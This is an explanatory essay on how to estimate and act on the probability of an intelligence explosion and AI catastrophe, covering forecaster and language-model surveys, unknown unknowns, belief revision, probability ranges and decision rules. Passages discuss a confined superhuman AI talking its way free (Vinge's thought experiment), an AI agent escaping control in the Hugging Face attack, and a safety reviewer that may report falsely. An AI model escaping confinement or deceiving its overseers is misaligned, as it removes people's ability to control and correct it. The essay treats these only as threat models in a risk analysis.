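The tournament results limit how much the speed of AI progress could matter. The superforecasters' 0.38% is the chance that people build sufficiently powerful AI by 2100 multiplied by the chance that such AI then causes extinction. If they became certain that people would build it by then and changed nothing else, their estimate would reach the experts' 3% only if they had originally put the chance of building it below 13%. If they had originally put that chance at 50%, their estimate would rise only to 0.76%.

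In FRI's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave an even chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. If superforecasters still think extinction is much less likely than experts do, the reason can't be that they expect slower progress on such tasks.

Good short-range calibration is also weak evidence of accuracy about distant dates, because small errors grow. If one forecaster thinks that time horizons double every four months and another thinks every five, their forecasts differ by a factor of 1.5 after a year. Noise in the measurements could hide that difference, so both could have excellent records on questions about the next few months. After five years their forecasts differ by a factor of eight.

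### Asking language models

In November 2026, a psychologist put the AI Impacts question about extinction and disempowerment to 241 language models from 33 developers (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). He asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, without web access. Each answer contained a probability, a 90% interval, the most likely cause and a short explanation.

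The models' median estimate was 10.0% and the mean was 10.2%. The middle 90% of models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the middle 90% of researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave between 0% and 70%. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, but they agreed with one another more closely. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate, though it raised the upper end of the interval. Models had to pick the most likely of four causes described in the prompt, and in 88% of answers they chose loss of control over AI. This is not evidence that they would have suggested it unprompted.

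The models' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their answers independently. They learn from much of the same text, including published surveys of AI researchers, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, for example, 241 answers are only as informative as about two independent ones. Kauk concludes that the models' position is unlikely to be an independent judgment and plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, shaped by later training.

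More expensive models gave higher estimates, with the typical estimate rising from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so Kauk considers whether their estimates might reflect information about their own abilities. The models might also have learned more of the published debate, or their developers might have trained them differently.

Language models' estimates give almost no new evidence to a reader who already knows the human surveys. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, because models trained on today's writing about AI would probably answer about 10% whether the true risk was 1% or 30%. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers withhold published forecasts from training, and whether they change as measured capabilities change. If the estimates stayed near 10% without the forecasts, copied numbers couldn't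 explain them, but the models could still have absorbed the same opinions from arguments and fiction about AI.

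## Whether an intelligence explosion is an unknown unknown

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone has the evidence to justify a probability of AI catastrophe. Someone could go further and argue that no evidence could ever change such a probability, because an intelligence explosion is an unknown unknown, a possibility beyond anything people can now conceive. The argument runs as follows:

1. An intelligence explosion would be unlike anything people have observed.
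2. Its mechanism and its effects lie outside present concepts.
3. Nobody can say how likely an observation would be under a hypothesis that lies outside present concepts.
4. Bayes' rule requires those likelihoods, so no evidence can raise or lower the probability of an explosion.

This would weaken sceptics' arguments as much as those of people who expect an explosion. If no evidence can raise the probability of an explosion, no evidence can lower it either, so neither 60 years without one nor a low estimate of the returns to research should reassure anyone.

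### Unprecedented events and unimagined ones

Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, but people can have evidence about an event before it first happens. When engineers warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986, NASA had never lost a shuttle. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares their warning with warnings about AI, points out that they had no large statistical trials to draw on. But they knew that hot gas had damaged the shuttle's rubber seals on earlier flights and that rubber stiffens in the cold. Parts of an intelligence explosion are familiar too, so researchers can estimate the returns to research without having seen an explosion.

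The claim that an explosion lies outside present concepts is more doubtful. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility if the person could take it into account in a decision without first gathering evidence or reflecting further. In one of their examples, loosely based on Australia in the 1920s, a conservationist must decide whether to release a moth to control an invasive cactus. She considers whether the moth will eat the cactus, but it doesn't occur to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. That possibility is an unknown unknown for her, and she gives it no probability.

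By this standard, an intelligence explosion has not been an unknown unknown since Good described it in 1965. Researchers now have equations for it. Even people who claim that an explosion would be unlike anything observed are assuming that they know enough about it to make the comparison.

People may not yet have imagined some aspects of an intelligence explosion, including the route to it. In 1993, Vinge listed intelligent computers as one of the routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Today's language models fit that category, though few of his readers could have pictured one. Those readers could still have estimated the probability of superhuman computers by 2030, because a person can judge how likely a broad possibility is without knowing every way it could happen.

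The date of an intelligence explosion is an ordinary unknown, since anyone can list the possible years, but it may depend on a discovery that nobody has thought of. The behavior of the resulting systems is similar, since people can ask whether the systems would take control without being able to imagine how.

### What Vinge said nobody could foresee

Vinge gave the best-known version of the claim that people cannot see past the singularity. He expected old models to become useless, and reported that science fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". He had only analogies, such as the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or two after the singularity. He also thought the event that set it off would probably surprise even the researchers responsible.

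But Vinge thought people could see the singularity approaching. He forecast a date and named signs to look for, such as machines taking over higher and higher levels of work and radical ideas becoming commonplace ever faster.

He also described what people would see if no singularity was coming. Some researchers suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could have put the computers of 1992 as much as ten orders of magnitude behind the brain. If so, he expected hardware performance to start levelling off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the complex design work needed for further progress. By saying which observations to expect in each case, Vinge supplied rough likelihoods for the singularity itself, whereas his opaque wall concerns what comes after it.

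He was even willing to predict that confining a superhuman system would be impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He argued that over some years of their own time, the readers could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free, although he didn't say what the advice would be.

A beginner playing chess against a world champion can predict the result without being able to predict the champion's moves, because the beginner knows that the champion is much better and wants to win. A superhuman AI's aims are uncertain, so its superior ability alone is not enough to predict hostility. If its aims do conflict with people's interests, that ability makes the outcome easier to predict.

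### What Popper said nobody could predict

The philosopher Karl Popper made a more general argument against predicting history. As an article on Mises Wire summarizes it, the growth of knowledge influences the course of history, and nobody can predict the growth of knowledge by rational methods, so nobody can predict the course of history.

*Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's reason for the claim about knowledge: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what the internet would be and how it would work, that knowledge would have existed in 1957, so it would not have been future knowledge.

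AI progress depends on new ideas, so Popper's argument applies to it. Nobody today can write down the algorithm that researchers will discover in 2028. But people can often predict how many discoveries there will be without knowing what they are. A patent office can estimate next year's applications and hire enough examiners, though nobody there can describe the inventions yet. The growth models work the same way, since people can estimate the returns to research without knowing what the next improvement will be.

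Such counting works best when progress consists of many small discoveries. If researchers pursue 100 independent ideas and each has a 50% chance of working, there is about a 96% chance that between 40 and 60 of them will work. If everything depends on one idea with a 50% chance, forecasters can't do better than even odds. Popper's argument therefore makes forecasting harder if Naam is right that a self-sustaining loop would need a few conceptual breakthroughs. Even then, forecasters can estimate the probability that somebody will make those breakthroughs, because the argument only rules out describing them in advance.

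*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes a thought experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that illustrates the difference between a broad prediction and a detailed one. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. They think the century would almost certainly have been very different, but that nobody can know how.

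Others have argued from the limits of prediction that superintelligence has a ceiling. The same paper quotes Lawrence, who points out that errors accumulate the further ahead one forecasts, and that extra computing power soon stops helping. He concludes that the ability to make intelligent decisions has a fundamental limit. The paper agrees that limits exist but says there is no reason to think people are close to them. In one forecasting tournament, the best participants were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. This shows that forecasters can improve on ordinary human performance, but not how far an AI system could go.

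### The catch-all hypothesis

Even if an intelligence explosion is a familiar idea, the evidence may have explanations that nobody has thought of. The statistician George Barnard raised this problem in an exchange with his colleague Leonard Savage, part of which *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces. Calculating the probability of a hypothesis with Bayes' rule requires weighing it against all the others, and Barnard thought nobody could list them all. Savage answered that anyone can complete the list by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "something else".

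The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* mentions an everyday example from medicine. When researchers discover a disease, doctors gain a new explanation for symptoms that they previously had to attribute to a catch-all of unlisted causes, which already included that disease.

A catch-all completes the list, but nobody can calculate how likely it makes the evidence. If C is the catch-all and C₁, C₂ and so on are the unimagined hypotheses it contains, the likelihood of an observation E is

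P(E | C) = P(E | C₁) × P(C₁ | C) + P(E | C₂) × P(C₂ | C) + …

Someone who has not thought of C₁ does not know how probable it makes E or how much weight it deserves. The likelihood is undefined in the sense that it could be anything from 0 to 1.

The unknown-unknown argument assumes that an undefined likelihood makes updating impossible, but this depends on how much probability the catch-all has. Take a reader who gives self-sustaining AI progress a 10% chance and then learns of a doubling in the speed of progress. As in the earlier worked update, the doubling has a probability of 0.6 if progress is self-sustaining and 0.3 under the ordinary explanations. The reader now also reserves some probability for explanations that nobody has thought of:

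| Starting probabilities | Self-sustaining progress, if the doubling is impossible under the catch-all | Self-sustaining progress, if the doubling is certain under the catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining 10%, ordinary explanations 80%, catch-all 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Self-sustaining 10%, ordinary explanations 40%, catch-all 50% | 33% | 9% |

If the reader assigns the catch-all a small probability, the evidence raises their 10% to between 15% and 20%. If they assign it 50%, they cannot tell whether the evidence should raise or lower their estimate. The unknown-unknown argument therefore holds for people who think the true explanation is probably one nobody has proposed, but not for people who think this is unlikely.

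Barnard preferred to talk about likelihoods instead of probabilities. One advantage is that readers can learn which of two named hypotheses the evidence favours, even if they cannot say how probable either is. In the example, the doubling is twice as likely under self-sustaining progress as under the ordinary explanations, so the odds between these two hypotheses in the first row of the table go from 1:8 to 1:4, whatever the catch-all implies.

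Two hypotheses, that an explosion happens by 2035 and that it doesn't, cover every possibility without a separate catch-all. But the reader still has to estimate how probable a doubling in the speed of progress is if no explosion happens, and there may be ways for progress to double in speed and then slow down that no one has imagined.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the catch-all always makes sense. To understand "everything I have not thought of", a person would need some idea of the complete set of possibilities, and there may be no such set. They are more comfortable with a modest version, which covers only the possibilities that a particular person suspects they have left out.

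People can use experience to judge how large the modest version should be. If a mechanic has traced 50 faults, and five had a cause that was not on the mechanic's original list, a catch-all of about 10% is reasonable for the next fault. Steele and Stefánsson think people do learn to recognise situations in which they have probably overlooked something. A person can then predict that they will become aware of new possibilities without being able to predict what those will be.

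### Reverse Bayesianism

Once somebody thinks of a new possibility, everyone who learns of it has to fit it in with the old ones. Bayes' rule does not cover this step, because it redistributes probability only among possibilities already on the list. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for it. If A and B are two incompatible possibilities that a person already considered, and P and P⁺ are the person's probabilities before and after the new one appears, then

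P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Adding the new possibility lowers the probability of each old one by the same proportion. This is the reverse of ordinary Bayesian learning, in which evidence rules out some possibilities and the probabilities of the rest rise by the same proportion.

For example, a reader might expect steady AI progress with a probability of 60%, stagnation with 30% and an intelligence explosion with 10%. The reader then hears of a fourth possibility, that AI will advance in short bursts with long pauses between them, and gives it 20%. The other three now share the remaining 80% in the old ratio of 6 to 3 to 1:

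| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 60% | 48% |
| Stagnation | 30% | 24% |
| Intelligence explosion | 10% | 8% |
| Bursts and pauses | not considered | 20% |

The probability of an explosion falls from 10% to 8%, although the reader has learned nothing about explosions. If the reader had given the new possibility 50%, the probability of an explosion would have fallen to 5%. The rule does not help the reader choose what probability to give the new possibility, as Karni and Vierø acknowledge. They reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has the same limitation, since it does not supply people's starting probabilities.

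The reader might also divide an old possibility into new ones, for example by realising that an explosion could take place inside a single company or spread across many. The 10% then splits into, say, 7% and 3%, but under the rule the total stays at 10%. Thinking of more routes to an explosion should not in itself make one more probable.

The rule also covers events that a person had given zero probability, which Bayes' rule can never raise. Karni and Vierø give the example of French doctors in Panama, who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but saw no connection between them. Once scientists discovered the connection, people had to give a positive probability to something they had considered impossible.

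In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule cannot hold in general. In one of their counterexamples, you see your partner, who had claimed to be working late, enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. You could then rationally change the ratio of your probabilities for an affair and an ordinary friendship, for example from 2:1 to 1:2.

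The rule fails here because the new possibility affects how likely the old ones are relative to each other. It can fail in the same way when a new possibility divides old ones. Steele and Stefánsson imagine a filmgoer who knows that the local cinema will show either a thriller or a comedy in a foreign language. The filmgoer then realises that the language could be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner is a simple person who would probably choose easy language, and the filmgoer associates easy language with thrillers, so a thriller now seems more likely.

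Forecasters of AI can be in the same position as the suspicious partner. Suppose a forecaster can explain a sudden doubling in the speed of progress only by a self-sustaining loop. If they then realise that a new training method could also cause it, they should become less confident in the loop. They might become more confident in it if they realise that AI systems could design new chips as well as better software.

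Defenders of the rule can reply that these cases involve two steps. The person first becomes aware of the new possibility, which leaves the old ratios unchanged, and then learns something from it, which changes them. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing new happens between the two steps that could explain the second. They accept that the rule may be right in narrower settings, for example when every new possibility is incompatible with all the old ones.

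Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead describes a process in which people first revise the set of possibilities they recognise and only then extend their beliefs to the new set. He thinks counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani show that we need a theory of how the set changes before we can choose a rule for extending beliefs.

None of these disagreements supports the unknown-unknown argument. Karni, Vierø and their critics all accept that people can rationally revise their probabilities when they think of something new, and the critics allow larger revisions than the rule does. An estimate made today is therefore provisional, but a reader who expects to discover new routes to an explosion and new obstacles to it in equal measure has no reason to raise or lower the estimate yet.

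### Allowing for a flawed model

An unimagined possibility can also hide inside a calculation, as a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that takes this into account. If X is the event and A means that the argument for its probability is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report on a risk gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound, because no argument can fully allow for its own failure. Ord and colleagues consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe in that case, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. Nearly all of that probability comes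 from the chance that the argument is flawed.

For an intelligence explosion, the obvious figure to examine is Tadepalli's 49%. Although it is only a share of draws, a reader might adopt it as a credence on the assumption that his model is sound. For illustration, say the reader thinks the model is sound with probability 0.6. If it is unsound, the chance of an explosion could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.9. The lowest and highest totals are then

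0.49 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.314

0.49 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.654

so the probability of an explosion lies between about 31% and 65%. The reader's trust in the model determines how wide this range is:

| Probability that the model is sound | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45% | 53% |
| 0.6 | 31% | 65% |
| 0.3 | 18% | 78% |

These inputs are invented, but they show that a modest doubt about whether the model is right can affect the estimate more than many of the uncertainties inside the model.

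Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the probability that an argument is sound in three parts: that its theory is adequate, that the model built on the theory is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. In Tadepalli's case, the theory is the economic account of how ideas get harder to find, and his model leaves out the chips that companies need for experiments. If a reader gave the theory 0.8, the model 0.8 given the theory, and the calculations 0.95, the probability of soundness would be their product, about 0.61.

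Even the calculations could be wrong. Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies that imply errors in about 1% to 2% of drug doses, although the staff had every reason to get them right. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found mistakes in roughly 11% of statistical results. Many of these were rounding or copying errors, which would rarely overturn a conclusion.

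Doubt about an argument tends to raise very low estimates and lower very high ones. If a sceptic calculates that the chance of an explosion is one in a million, almost any error would mean that the true chance is higher. With a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10% chance of an explosion if it is flawed, the total rises to about 0.5%. The same doubts would lower an estimate of 99% to about 95%. An estimate near the middle, like 49%, can move either way. In every case, the probability of an explosion if the argument fails needs a justification, without which the 0.5% is no better founded than the one in a million.

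Evidence can narrow the range. For example, if software efficiency grows next year at the rate the model implies, the probability that the model is sound rises from 0.6 to 0.75. This assumes that growth at that rate had a probability of 0.5 if the model is sound and 0.25 if it isn't. The range then shrinks to between 38% and 59%, provided the result does not change the other inputs. The 0.25 is a guess, because "the model is unsound" covers every way the model could be wrong.

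A second argument can also help if it is independent of the first. If two independent models each have a 40% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 16%. The existing growth models share data and equations, so adding a second one reduces doubt much less.

### What resists updating

Unimagined possibilities complicate estimates of automation the least, because people can observe how much research AI systems do, whatever methods the systems use. Evidence about whether and why progress is accelerating also affects the probability of an explosion, but it covers only past progress. Far beyond that progress, unimagined obstacles or shortcuts could matter more than anything in the models, so the evidence may support only a range of probabilities.

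Vinge and Popper are right that we can learn almost nothing from today's observations about the detailed course of events after an intelligence explosion. Nobody has listed the possible outcomes specifically enough for us to work out which observations would favour one over another.

Hostility is partly an unknown unknown. Its definition specifies an outcome but not the means, so a reader can raise or lower its estimated probability after seeing how AI agents behave, without foreseeing how they might take control. However, safety tests mostly check for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

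Suppose a reader puts the risk of a hostile intelligence explosion at 10%, with eight percentage points from ways of losing control that researchers have listed and two from ways nobody has thought of. Safeguards that removed three-quarters of the listed risk would cut the total to 4%, and half of that would come from unlisted dangers. Perfect safeguards against every listed danger would still leave 2%, unless some of them also worked against unlisted ones, as general safeguards such as limits on what an AI system can access might.

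The 2% can also change, because people can track how often AI systems surprise them. The severity of the Hugging Face attack surprised Cotra, but more than 30 years earlier Vinge had imagined a confined AI getting free. The attack is therefore better evidence about a known danger than about the number of unknown ones. It would be a reason to raise the 2% if an AI agent escaped control by a method on nobody's list, and a reason to lower it if every incident for many years fitted the existing lists, although much more capable systems might still find methods that today's systems cannot.

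## Ranges of probability and decisions without a single number

A reader who doubts the models and allows for unimagined possibilities may end up with a range of probabilities for a hostile intelligence explosion, such as 1% to 50%. Some philosophers and statisticians think a range is the right way to hold a belief when there is little evidence. People can update a range and base decisions on it, but both are harder than with a single number.

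### Knight's distinction and Ellsberg's urn

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate the chances, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they cannot, as when a company launches a new kind of product. In the same year John Maynard Keynes argued that people cannot put a number on the probability of some arguments, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*.

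Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that the distinction can affect people's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes his problem, in which an urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but many of the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

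Both times they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know (one third for red, two thirds for "blue or yellow"). No single set of probabilities fits both choices. If r, b and y are the probabilities of the three colours, preferring red to blue means that r is greater than b. Preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" means that b + y is greater than r + y, so b is greater than r.

The choices make sense for someone who thinks the chance of blue could be anywhere from zero to two thirds and judges each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning. That chance is higher for red (one third) than for blue (zero), and higher for "blue or yellow" (two thirds) than for "red or yellow" (one third). Another, simpler explanation is that people suspect that whoever offers the bet has filled the urn to make them lose.

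### What a range adds

An imprecise probability works like a committee whose members each hold a precise probability compatible with the evidence. The range runs from the lowest of these probabilities to the highest.

A range of probabilities can show how much evidence supports a belief. Suppose one coin has come up heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and a second coin, which may be biased, has never been tossed. A person who has to give one number might put the chance of heads at 50% for both. With ranges, they could give the tested coin a narrow range around 50% and the untested coin a range from 0 to 100%.

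Defenders of precise probabilities reply that the two coins differ in how much new evidence changes the probability. Under Laplace's rule, one more head raises the probability of heads on the next toss from 50% to 67% for the untested coin, but only to 50.5% for the tested one. This accounts well for how much evidence each belief rests on, but it doesn't justify the choices in Ellsberg's problem.

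Ranges can also arise from precise numbers. Suppose a reader gives an intelligence explosion a 50% chance and gives developers a 60% chance of failing to instil the aims they intend, but has no idea how the two are related. The chance of both is then between 10% and 50%. The usual method of multiplying the chances gives 30%, but it assumes the two events are independent.

### Updating a range

To update a range, each committee member applies Bayes' rule. If the range is 1% to 50% and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, the lowest member's odds go from 1:99 to 3:99 and the highest member's odds go from 1:1 to 3:1. The new range is about 3% to 75%.

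Every member has moved in the same direction, but the range has become wider in percentage points. It would take much stronger evidence to bring the members together. For example, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would give a range of 91% to 99.9%. If the likelihood ratio also varies among the members, from 1 to 6, the original range becomes 1% to 86%.

Evidence does not change a range from 0 to 1. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, a member who started at about 0.3% is at 1%, and one who started at about 97% is at 99%. For any probability between 0 and 1, some member started at a value that the update moves there, so the committee still covers the whole range, even if the likelihood ratio is a million. Philosophers call this failure to learn "belief inertia".

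Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses a coin whose bias is completely unknown. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, most people would be confident that the coin is close to fair. But someone who rules out no starting opinion about the bias would still give heads on the next toss a probability range of 0 to 1. The philosopher James Joyce, who defends imprecise probabilities, accepts this result. He argues that learning requires some prior view of how data should change one's opinions, and a person in complete ignorance has no such view.

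Starting with a narrower range does not solve the problem. Suppose every member starts between 10% and 90%. One might start at 85% and hold that opinion as firmly as if it came from 6,000 earlier tosses. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, this member is still at 80%. Vallinder proves that, for any set of tosses and any value in the original range, some member will be stubborn enough to hold that value after the tosses.

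The committee can learn if it excludes stubborn members. If each member's initial opinion carries no more weight than ten earlier tosses, the same data shrink the range from 10–90% to about 49.6–50.4%. But the evidence doesn't determine the limit of ten, so someone has to choose it. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* presents this as a dilemma for people who want their beliefs to reflect only the evidence. They can either admit every opinion and learn nothing, or exclude some opinions without evidence against them.

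Defenders of probability ranges have several replies. The statistician Peter Walley thought it appropriate that someone who starts in complete ignorance stays there whatever the evidence, and noted that slightly narrower ranges can still lead to reasonable conclusions. The philosopher Susanna Rinard argues that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. Others would change the updating rule to discard any probability assignment that made the observed data extremely unlikely.

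These replies make ranges usable, but accepting them means giving up the idea that evidence alone determines the range. For an intelligence explosion, that seems a reasonable trade for being able to learn from measurements.

### When evidence widens a range

Evidence can also turn a precise belief into a range, which philosophers call dilation. Roger White's example uses a fair coin and a claim about which you know nothing, so your probability for the claim ranges from 0 to 1. Someone who knows whether the claim is true writes the correct answer, "true" or "false", on the heads side and the other answer on the tails side, then paints over the markings that show which side is which. Before the toss, your probability of heads is 50%. If the coin lands with "true" facing up, it has landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so your probability of heads now also ranges from 0 to 1. The range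 would be the same if "false" faced up.

A safety review could have the same effect. Suppose a reader gives an AI model a 50% chance of being safe, and another AI system reviews it. The reviewer either always reports the truth or always reports the opposite, and the reader gives it a 20% to 90% chance of being truthful. If the reviewer reports that the model is safe, the reader's 50% becomes a range of 20% to 90%. If the reviewer reports that the model is unsafe, the 50% becomes a range of 10% to 80%.

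White argues that a person who knows their range will widen whatever happens should already have the wide range. Defenders reply that each committee member is responding correctly. In the coin example, a member who is 90% sure of the claim should become 90% sure of heads on seeing "true" and 10% sure on seeing "false". The members agreed about the coin before the toss, and they disagree about it afterwards because they already disagreed about the claim.

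This explains dilation but doesn't make it harmless. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, roughly, free information is worth having on average for a person with precise probabilities, but a person with a range may have reason to avoid it. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, Bradley and Steele consider whether a different updating rule or limits on the starting range could prevent or reduce the problem.

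### Does action reveal a number?

Precise Bayesians argue that people reveal a probability whenever they act. Suppose a company pays $1 million for a safeguard that would certainly prevent a $100 million loss. If it cares only about average losses, it acts as if the loss has at least a 1% chance. If it would refuse to pay $5 million, it acts as if the chance is below 5%. Enough offers at different prices would narrow the range to a single number.

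The philosopher Adam Elga adds that people without such a number can miss a sure gain. He imagines someone offered two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Accepting both guarantees a $5 profit. If the person's probability of heads is a range from 0 to 1, the average return on each bet could be anything from a $10 loss to a $15 gain, so they might refuse both. Critics found a decision rule for ranges that forbids refusing both, and Elga acknowledged this. Other defenders of ranges think refusing both can be reasonable.

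The probability implied by someone's actions may not be based on evidence. The philosopher Mark Kaplan points out that a person forced to name a probability may say 80% without having a reason to choose that number. Similarly, a government's spending on AI safety might imply a 2% risk just because of how much money was left in the budget.

A version of Kaplan's objection also applies to ranges. If 30% is too precise for the evidence, 1% and 50% may be too precise as the ends of a range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that every model of belief simplifies, and people should add only as much detail as they need. Ranges are also harder to score. A scoring rule for single probabilities can ensure that forecasters expect their best score only if they report their honest opinion. Researchers have proved that no rule that scores a range with a single number can fully ensure this.

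### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander drew opposite conclusions from uncertainty about AI. Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argued that when printing and the fossil fuel era began, nobody had much idea what changes would follow. He recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, treating every specific scenario as unlikely. He also warned that arguing about the future makes people pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than all the ways a society might hold together.

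Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that "it will be fine" does not follow from "we have no idea what will happen". If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, people would be radically uncertain about what would happen, and that uncertainty would not reassure them.

Alexander considered several defenses of Cowen's conclusion. One is that none of about a hundred major inventions has killed humanity. He countered that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors, which gives a base rate near 100%. Another defense is that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. He pointed out that anyone could make the starship seem safer by listing more things the aliens might want. Unlikely scenarios can also add up to a large risk.

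Alexander's rule for total uncertainty is no better founded. He says that a statement you know nothing about should get a probability of 50%. But someone who knows nothing about the marbles in an urn would then have to give 50% each to drawing a red, a blue and a yellow one, which adds up to 150%. He did not use this rule for his own 33% estimate of the risk from AI, which he says came from thinking about the question at length.

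Cowen's better argument doesn't require the risk to be low. He thinks the long period of American safety and slow technological change is ending anyway, so people can't choose to keep things as they are. AI may bring immense benefits and help with other dangers, and if the United States waits, China may take the lead. He therefore wants to "take the plunge". This argument concerns the alternatives to AI progress, and Alexander doesn't answer it with his starship example.

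*Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* accepts that the plunge into AI is under way but still argues for concentrating on sensible measures that could make it safer. Cowen himself supports research on giving AI systems the right aims and has funded some of it. The remaining disagreement is over costly measures, such as slowing AI development. According to *Open Thread 270*, Cowen and Alexander each replied once more, partly to dispute whether Alexander had misunderstood Cowen's original essay.

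If probabilities of AI catastrophe are unreliable, confident dismissal is as unjustified as confident alarm. Someone who rejects an estimate of 10% for lack of evidence needs evidence to rely on 0.01%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act, and they recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on the essay adds that the policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk is high. Better protection against hackers might qualify, since it is useful whether or not AI systems ever try to take control.

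### Three decision rules

A policy can be worth adopting even if it would leave us worse off were the risk negligible. Suppose a government can let AI companies carry on unchanged, require precautions or halt development. Let p be the chance that carrying on unchanged would lead to a hostile intelligence explosion, with a range of 1% to 50% and a middle estimate of 10%. The payoffs below are invented. Precautions reduce benefits by 10 units and prevent most of the expected damage.

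| Option | Payoff if AI would not turn hostile | Payoff if it would | Expected value at 10% | Lowest expected value in the range | Largest regret in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | −1,000 | −10 | −450 | 450 |
| Precautions | 90 | −200 | 61 | −55 | 55 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89 |

The expected value weights each payoff by its probability. For precautions at 10%, it is 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 200 = 61, the highest of the three. A government that uses the middle estimate should therefore require precautions.

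A government that uses the worst-case rule judges each option at the least favourable probability in the range, which is 50% for both carrying on and taking precautions. It chooses to halt, because halting has a value of 0 and the other two options have values of −55 and −450.

Regret is how much worse an option is than the best option at the same probability. At 1%, carrying on has an expected value of 89, so halting has a regret of 89. At 50%, halting is best, so precautions have a regret of 55. Precautions have the smallest maximum regret.

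None of the three rules leads to carrying on unchanged. They differ on halting partly because its payoff in the table is zero whatever happens. If Cowen is right that nobody can preserve the present situation, halting might instead have a payoff of −100, and all three rules would then lead to precautions. They would also give the same answer if precautions reduced the loss from 1,000 to 50 instead of 200. So finding out how well precautions work may help a government more than trying to narrow the range of probabilities.

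With the payoffs in the table, precautions have the highest expected value for any p between about 1.2% and 31%, so someone who puts the risk at 3% and someone who puts it at 30% can choose the same policy. Evidence can also rule out an option while leaving a wide range. Carrying on is best at 1%, the bottom of the original range. After the update with a likelihood ratio of 3, the range starts at about 3%, and carrying on is no longer best anywhere in it.

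Each rule has a weakness. The worst-case rule depends heavily on the top of the range, so a high but poorly supported estimate can determine the decision. Adding another option can change which one the least-regret rule selects. Expected value requires a middle estimate, and if the possible loss is enormous, even a tiny probability can dominate the calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that with billions of lives at stake, a 1% risk could seem to justify stopping AI development, even if little evidence supports the 1%.

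### Decisions tied to measured thresholds

A government or company can also decide in advance to act when a measurement reaches a certain level. A town beside a river might plan to evacuate when the water reaches four metres, so the officials who watch the gauge don't need to estimate the probability of a flood.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold of this kind for "dramatic acceleration", a sustained doubling, caused by AI, in the pace of AI progress. People who disagree about whether the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% or 30% can still check whether the company has reached the threshold if they agree on how to measure the acceleration, what counts as sustained and how much of the acceleration AI caused.

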